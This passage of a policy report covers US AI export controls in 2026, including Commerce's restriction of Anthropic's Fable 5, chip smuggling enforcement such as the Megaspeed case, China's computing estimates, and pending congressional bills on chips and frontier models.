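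In practice, however, the license requirement worked as a recall, because anyone could sign up for the product and Anthropic could not tell its customers apart. Anthropic had released Fable 5 without permission and no general rule followed, so Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* overstates the legal position when it concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. But a developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review now knows that Commerce may act after release if officials are unhappy. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, objected that the government had gone past its own framework to "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had."

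Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The company complained that Commerce had used such a power without the assessment or the protections. Rozenshtein agrees that a licensing regime would need a framework from Congress, with meaningful standards and a defined process.

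### Other developers and Chinese models

According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) connects OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 that month to the action against Anthropic and attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration.

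The House members asked Lutnick whether he had sent equivalent letters to other developers or intended to. Outsiders cannot easily check, because a company that receives an is-informed letter may prefer to comply quietly. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic had to explain why two products were no longer available. If Commerce restricted a model before its release, customers might not notice. The explicit threat in Lutnick's June 30 letter applies only to Anthropic.

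Export controls do little to restrict Chinese models. A license requirement can stop an American company from sending technology abroad, but the Chinese company Moonshot does not need to export its Kimi models from the United States. Entry 4E091 could have covered some foreign models through its foreign direct product rule, but it applied only to closed-weight models, and BIS has repealed the entry.

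Open weights from an American developer are a harder case. Commerce could try to stop their publication with a letter, since foreign users would download them immediately and so receive the technology itself. But the letter would have to arrive before publication. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. They are clearly right about open weights that are already public, because a foreign user who has a copy no longer depends on an American company's servers.

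## Enforcement and effects of the chip controls

BIS usually learns about smuggling after the chips have left the country. The best recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, although the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. China still has far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models trail American ones by only about six months. Supporters and critics disagree about how much the controls explain either gap.

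### How BIS finds and punishes violations

Exporters make the first check. Before shipping controlled chips, a company must screen its customers against the Entity List, ask how they will use the chips, and resolve any warning signs. BIS depends on these checks because it cannot inspect every shipment. In fiscal year 2024, it had a budget of about $191 million and a staff of several hundred, who also write the rules and decide license applications for all kinds of dual-use goods.

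Officials visit some buyers in person. BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks. A visit shows what is in a building on one day, and the owner can move the equipment afterward. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, counts the 2,400 chips in one broker's $120 million order as smuggled, although the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, according to a press account the group lists.

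When BIS finds a violation, it can send a warning letter, impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or issue a denial order that takes away a party's export privileges. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 455 warning letters, issued 29 denial orders, and reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures. Its investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies. These totals cover everything BIS regulates, so they do not show how often it catches chip smugglers.

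BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million for 2024, but a few large cases made up much of the increase. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty BIS has imposed. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* explains that the company had sent machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and then to the Chinese foundry SMIC without the required license. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed while penalties have risen.

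Fines work better on companies like these than on smugglers. According to Epoch AI, banned chips resell in China for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler could make $50 million to $100 million before expenses on a shipment bought for $100 million. If the authorities detected one shipment in four, which is close to Epoch AI's central assumption, and imposed the maximum civil fine of $200 million each time, the expected fine would be $50 million per shipment. That only equals the low end of the profit, and a shell company might have no money left to pay the fine. Prison is therefore probably the stronger deterrent for smugglers.

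BIS can also cut off a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List, as it did with 142 parties in fiscal year 2025. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that BIS then added no one between October 2025 and November 23, 2026. It cites a June Reuters report that the government was holding off on adding DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Listed companies may also be able to buy through subsidiaries that BIS has not named. Commerce has suspended until January 10, 2027, a rule that covers listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries.

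### Smuggling cases

By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The cases differ greatly in size and in how far they have progressed.

Based on the plea deal of the Texas company Hao Global, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 28 million, more than twice what a foreign data center may now provide to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a license.

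The largest case, still unproven, involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that several employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company, which sent most of them to China through brokers. They allege in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion worth of servers would contain about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s because many were newer models.

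In a third case, authorities arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on October 1, 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. At the price per chip implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro figures, $300 million would buy roughly 10,000 chips.

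Some buyers may not need a smuggling network to get restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, studied three routes by which these chips likely reach China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, became the most disputed enforcement case, although prosecutors have not charged it. According to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of those chips reached China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls.

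On November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments published an unusual joint statement about the open investigation. They said Commerce had begun it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and had asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation.

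Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has demanded to know why Commerce did not act after a classified May 2026 warning about Megaspeed, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) cites an Axios report that Lutnick received a classified memo that spring about a suspected Chinese spy with ties to Nvidia's chief executive. US officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive of spying, which China denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The government has not published the warning, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included evidence that chips went to China.

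Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the government's internal dispute public on November 13. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen."

In a letter to Lutnick two days later, Cantwell cited reports that Commerce had suspended its inquiry in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, apparently with Under Secretary Kessler's permission. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* adds that the Justice Department had asked for the case. A person familiar with BIS's investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. Cantwell also asked whether Cantor Fitzgerald's reported $1.2 billion stake in Nvidia, held when Trump nominated Lutnick, had compromised enforcement. Lutnick's sons now run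 the financial firm. His spokesperson declined to comment on the letter, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access*.

Senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked for records by December 1 on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether Commerce had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Several Republicans also want explanations. Singh reports in *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* that Representative Darin LaHood, a member of the House committee on China, called on Lutnick to testify.

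On November 23, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The same day, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, a post he had resigned from on November 12. One of the six other companies is a unit of Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

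Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that BIS had left Footnote 4, a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods, out of Megaspeed's listing. He argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that the general rule on foreign-made AI chips already covers the most advanced ones. The omission therefore matters mainly for less advanced chips.

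The 17-month delay is harder to explain. The government might have wanted to avoid alerting Megaspeed to the investigation, but the company knew about it after the June 2025 visit. Nvidia's decision to stop selling reduced the harm from the delay, though it did not bind other suppliers.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people connected with it. According to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*, Singapore police did not find enough evidence that the former chief executive had made false statements in server purchases, but warned her for giving false information that played down her role in the company.

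### Checking where a chip is

BIS agents had to travel to Singapore to inspect Megaspeed. The July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed that the government explore location verification, in which a chip itself provides evidence that it has not moved to a prohibited country.

A trusted server whose location is known sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

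distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometers away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. A smuggler cannot fool the test by routing the signal through another computer, because the detour only makes the answer slower.

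The method has several limits:

- A slow answer proves little, because an ordinary network delay can make a nearby chip look far away.
- The test needs servers near the chips and works poorly close to a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under a millisecond.
- A thief who extracts the secret key can put it in another device and answer from the approved location.
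- An owner can disconnect a chip from the internet. Officials would then know that it had stopped answering, but not where it was.
- The chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A server in Malaysia would pass the test while a company in Beijing used it remotely.

Even so, verification could help BIS decide where to send its inspectors. If 50,000 chips from one buyer stopped responding, officials would have a reason to visit within days. Verification would be voluntary unless the government required it, as the Chip Security Act would.

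### How much computing power China has

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's speed by that of an H100. This puts different chips on one scale but ignores memory and software, so it overstates what Huawei's chips can do in practice.

The estimates below come from Epoch AI, the Institute for Progress (a Washington think tank) and two articles in the newsletter ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Institute for Progress figures come from ServerNews's Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article.

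| What the estimate covers | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power rented abroad, 2026 | 1 million | Institute for Progress |
| Rented clusters usable for frontier work, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | ChinaTalk |
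| China's total, spring 2026 | About 2.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| China's total, 2026, including rented and smuggled chips | 4.6 million | Institute for Progress |

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China, then combined the results. It first added up alleged cases of diversion, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated sales on China's black market from the number of vendors and the amount each one sold, which gave 700,000.

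Two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Epoch AI also based its assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates are similar but are not independent evidence. Epoch AI based part of its model on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used the same estimate as its starting point. CNAS (2025) drew some of its own data from 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces and called their stock figures "patchy and likely unreliable."

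Customs records provide a better independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but it does not show how many of the servers contained banned chips.

**Chinese production.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. It based the estimate on how many chips Huawei could build with each source of memory available to it. It expects about 430,000 of the chips to use stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025, and another 750,000 to use a slower type of memory than high-bandwidth memory.

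Other researchers also find a large gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, even under generous assumptions. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of American production, according to Feith's Senate testimony.

**Rented capacity.** *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access will provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third in April, but at about a fifth in November. In November, it also put remote access at a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's large revision is a good reason to treat all of these shares as approximate.

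ChinaTalk published two similar estimates of China's total AI chips in spring 2026. One writer counted chips and got about 2.7 million, while another estimated how much computing China's AI services needed and got 2.8 million. The agreement is only weak confirmation because the second estimate assumes that China uses 20 percent of its chips at any moment. Across that writer's own range of 10 to 30 percent, the same method gives about 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

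### The American lead in computing and in models

The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, according to the Institute for Progress. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of seven to one. The two ratios measure different things. Epoch AI's counts chips by location, regardless of use, so a server in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company does not count toward China's share.

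The gap between models looks much smaller. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. CAISI's 2026 evaluations found gaps of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2.

The two findings are compatible because a lead in months depends on how quickly the frontier moves. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarizes the Institute for Progress's calculation that 16 times the computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so the calculation implies that each doubling adds a little over three months.

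The actual lead is about half the predicted 13 months, and the institute attributes the shortfall to distillation, or training on the answers of American models. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted such efforts by Chinese developers, while Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model. Distillation probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but the institute's figure depends on the 13-month prediction being right. If Chinese engineers are unusually efficient, or China has more chips than researchers think, distillation would explain less.

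Tests of released models also leave out unreleased ones and do not measure how many customers a company can serve. A Chinese developer with few chips might match an American model's score but be unable to offer its own model to as many people.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls give China a protected market for its own chips. If they are right, Chinese chipmakers should sell more, improve faster and take a larger share of the domestic market than they would have without the controls.

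Chinese AI chipmakers' sales are growing. Huawei expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2030, as Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei chips.

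These figures fit the critics' claim, but they do not prove it. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, and it has kept out many American chips that Washington was willing to license. Demand for AI has also grown so quickly that Huawei would probably have sold more chips anyway. Institute for Progress researchers argue that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips even if American companies could sell freely.

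Production data are a better test of the two claims than revenue. Huawei is limited mainly by supply, while the critics' argument depends on demand. It cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, and its manufacturing partner SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. American and allied controls restrict both. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

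American officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now puts the number at 800,000. Many of those chips contained parts made by TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix, so the higher number reflects Huawei's success in stockpiling and smuggling foreign components more than China's ability to make them.

Controls on finished chips probably give Huawei more customers, while controls on manufacturing limit how many chips it can make for them. For now the limit on manufacturing matters more. Current production figures can't rule out that the critics will be right about the 2030s, if the money Chinese companies earn today pays for memory factories and for machines that replace foreign ones.

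### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of the controls also claim that a shortage of chips holds back Chinese developers. If so, China should have less computing power than its companies would buy in an open market, developers should make great efforts to get foreign chips, and new restrictions should delay their models.

The first prediction is difficult to test because Chinese companies also have less money. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies. China would therefore probably trail in computing power even without controls. However, the American lead in training computing power is about twice as large as the lead in spending, so the controls may have contributed to it. The controls may also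 have caused some of the spending gap, since a company cannot buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell to it.

The evidence for the second prediction is stronger. Buyers pay well above the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, and Chinese companies rent foreign data centers on a huge scale. They would have little reason to do either if Huawei could meet their needs. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group show signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented or illegally obtained. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that limited computing power forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions.

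The size of the effect on models is much less certain, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls. A lag of six to eight months is consistent with both the supporters' view that the controls kept China from catching up and the critics' view that they achieved little and Chinese developers trailed for other reasons, such as having less money.

The November 2026 rule on remote access offers a better test of whether the controls matter because it affects some developers more than others. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Analyst Paul Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers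 than some of their competitors do. If the controls matter, these two companies should fall behind Chinese developers that train mostly in China.

Early evidence on whether the controls slow Chinese AI is ambiguous. Reuters reported on November 26 that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due that month, was late, and one source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect, and existing data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get licenses. American developers were also trying to stop distillation at the time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to affect smaller updates first and the limits on computing power to affect the long training runs behind flagship models. Delays to flagship models in 2027, particularly at Moonshot and Alibaba, would therefore be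 the clearest evidence yet that the controls are working.

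## What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has passed the statutes that let presidents control chip exports and collect information from AI developers, but it has left nearly all the details to the executive branch. It may soon set more of the details on chip exports itself. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip export bills into the annual defense authorization act, although neither chamber had voted on the final text. The main House bill on frontier models was much further from passage.

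### What a president could undo in a day

A president could revoke Executive Order 14409 with one signature. Agencies would then have no instruction to run the classified cyber tests or the framework for pre-release access. The Commerce Department could close CAISI, its model testing center, almost as easily, because no statute establishes it.

The chip rules are only slightly more durable. The performance limits, the presumption of denial for the most powerful chips, and the limit on renting to Chinese companies are in BIS regulations, which the agency can change without asking for public comment. A president who wanted to sell B200s to China could have BIS publish a new license review policy, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

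Only Congress can repeal ECRA, the Defense Production Act or the August 2025 law on annual license reports. The first two mostly set out what the executive may do. The reporting law requires it only to tell Congress about licensing decisions after BIS has made them.

### Two years of defense bills

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy each year. Congress has passed it every year for the last half century, so members often attach other bills to it. ECRA became law as part of the fiscal 2019 act, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

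In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its fiscal 2026 NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the measure to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips. A company seeking an export license would have to advertise the chips for at least 15 business days and certify that it had no comparable unfilled orders from American buyers, ExecutiveGov reports.

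The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration thought the bill would undermine its strategy of selling American chips around the world and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China. Nvidia also lobbied against the bill, and negotiators dropped it from the final act. BIS then adopted a version of the idea in its January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. BIS can drop that condition at any time, which it could not do if the condition were set by statute.

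Congress tried again with the fiscal 2027 act. By October, the full House had passed its version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's version contained three chip bills, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that House and Senate leaders approved the three bills for the final text, and that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on December 3. Both chambers still had to pass the act, and the president had to sign it.

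| Bill | What Commerce, mainly through BIS, would do | Gap it would close | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | License chip sales to China and similar countries only after American buyers have had first refusal | No statute gives American buyers priority | Left out of the fiscal 2026 NDAA; referred to Senate Banking in November 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips | The executive can permit such sales by changing a rule | Approved for the final fiscal 2027 NDAA |
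| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447, S. 1705) | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | BIS often does not know where chips go after export | Approved for the final fiscal 2027 NDAA |
| MATCH Act (S. 4281, H.R. 8170) | Impose controls on foreign chipmaking tools after a period of talks with allies | Foreign toolmakers can still supply and service some Chinese factories | Approved for the final fiscal 2027 NDAA |
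| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683, S. 3519) | Require licenses for foreigners' use of controlled items over a network | ECRA does not clearly cover use without a transfer | Passed the House 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026; referred to Senate Banking |

Bills that have not become law when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 expire, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

### What the chip bills would change

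Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. He wanted Congress to oversee sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). Under arms export law, the president notifies Congress of large sales, and Congress can stop one by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. A statutory ban is much stronger because the president cannot allow the sale without a new law.

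Accounts of the ban differ on its length. Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November version as permanent. If Trump signed the act in late December 2026, an 18-month ban could end in June 2028, before the earliest date he has suggested for Blackwell sales to China. A permanent ban would rule those sales out. In both accounts, the ban covers chips a generation newer than the H200, so it would not by itself end BIS's case-by-case licensing of H200s.

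The act's remote access provisions would also strengthen the legal basis for the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers, which some lawyers think exceeds BIS's authority. The White House added provisions on this subject but had not endorsed any of the three bills by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The Remote Access Security Act is broader. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item subject to American jurisdiction, according to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. An AI model could be such an item, so the bill might have settled whether Commerce could restrict foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's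 *Remote Access Security Act*, and is not among the three bills approved for the defense act. If Congress passes only those three, Commerce's power over rented chips will be clearer than its power over hosted models.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Congress.gov data in The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that implementing the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, which is small even relative to BIS's budget.

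The Semiconductor Industry Association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia has since weakened that objection by announcing on November 30 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. The announcement suggests tracking can work in data centers whose operators cooperate, but it remains unproven against smugglers who try to defeat it.

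The MATCH Act would help BIS restrict China's ability to make its own chips. Negotiators softened it slightly, so toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

### Bills on frontier models

No law requires a developer to have a frontier model tested or to tell the government that the model exists, and a separate group of bills would close this gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have written the two most detailed House proposals. They released the first, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which invites comments but has no bill number, so Congress cannot vote on it. On July 23 they introduced the second, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which developed the draft's provisions on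 frontier models. It was still in two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The table compares the proposals using two documents from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
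|---|---|---|
| Agency in charge | CAISI, established by statute | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Who must hire a licensed outside verifier | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Power to stop a model | None described | Temporary emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
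| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| State laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times the center's current budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale. CAISI would license the outside verifiers and could charge fees to them and to large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to its summary, the new under secretary would handle licensing. The summary does not mention CAISI.

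Under the FRONTIER Act, any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time of deployment. Larger developers would also have to follow a published safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the government. The largest would need a licensed verifier with continuous access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary.

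Neither proposal would require government tests before release. The outside verifier would judge the company's safeguards, and the summaries describe no right for the NSA or CAISI to run an unreleased model. In that respect, the bills are closer to a compulsory version of the September 2026 accord than of Order 14409.

Other bills would require evaluation before deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the most advanced models submit to an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), which mainly targets discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending and which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Neither bill has become law.

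The FRONTIER Act's emergency power can be compared with Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The act would let the secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of contributing, in a single incident, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary renewed it. The secretary would have to explain the basis for each order and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could get an expedited hearing and go to court.

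Fable 5 might not have met that standard. For cyber weapons, the bill counts only help that is not already publicly available, and Anthropic says eight other models reproduced the result that worried officials. But the bill might not have prevented the letter. It would make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds." Commerce could argue that the danger it had cited, that foreign military intelligence might use the models, was a separate ground.

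### State laws and the price of a federal duty

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier models. Technology companies want Congress to override, or preempt, such laws so that they can follow one national standard. Their first major attempt failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband program. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president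 nor the FTC can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot do so by itself, but the government can ask courts to strike a law down, and a state may weaken its law before they rule. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before a court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

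In its National Policy Framework, published on March 20, 2026, the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework only makes recommendations, so it gives no agency new power. According to the Congressional Research Service, it recommended on security that the government consult industry and plan for potential concerns. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

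The administration also opposed Utah's HB 286, a bill similar to what some members of Congress want nationally. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February a White House office told a state Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable," and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

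State laws make a federal testing duty more likely because they give companies a reason to accept federal duties in return for uniform rules. That reason would weaken if Trump's task force got the state laws struck down. But preempting state laws makes a testing duty less likely, because it turns some natural supporters of federal rules against the bills. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake," according to ArcaMax, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it.

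Timing is another problem because the FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write its main rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, warned that Congress should not override state laws before their federal replacements are ready.

Trahan responded in November with an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a "harmonized national approach." The revised bill would not create one, because states could still set stricter rules.

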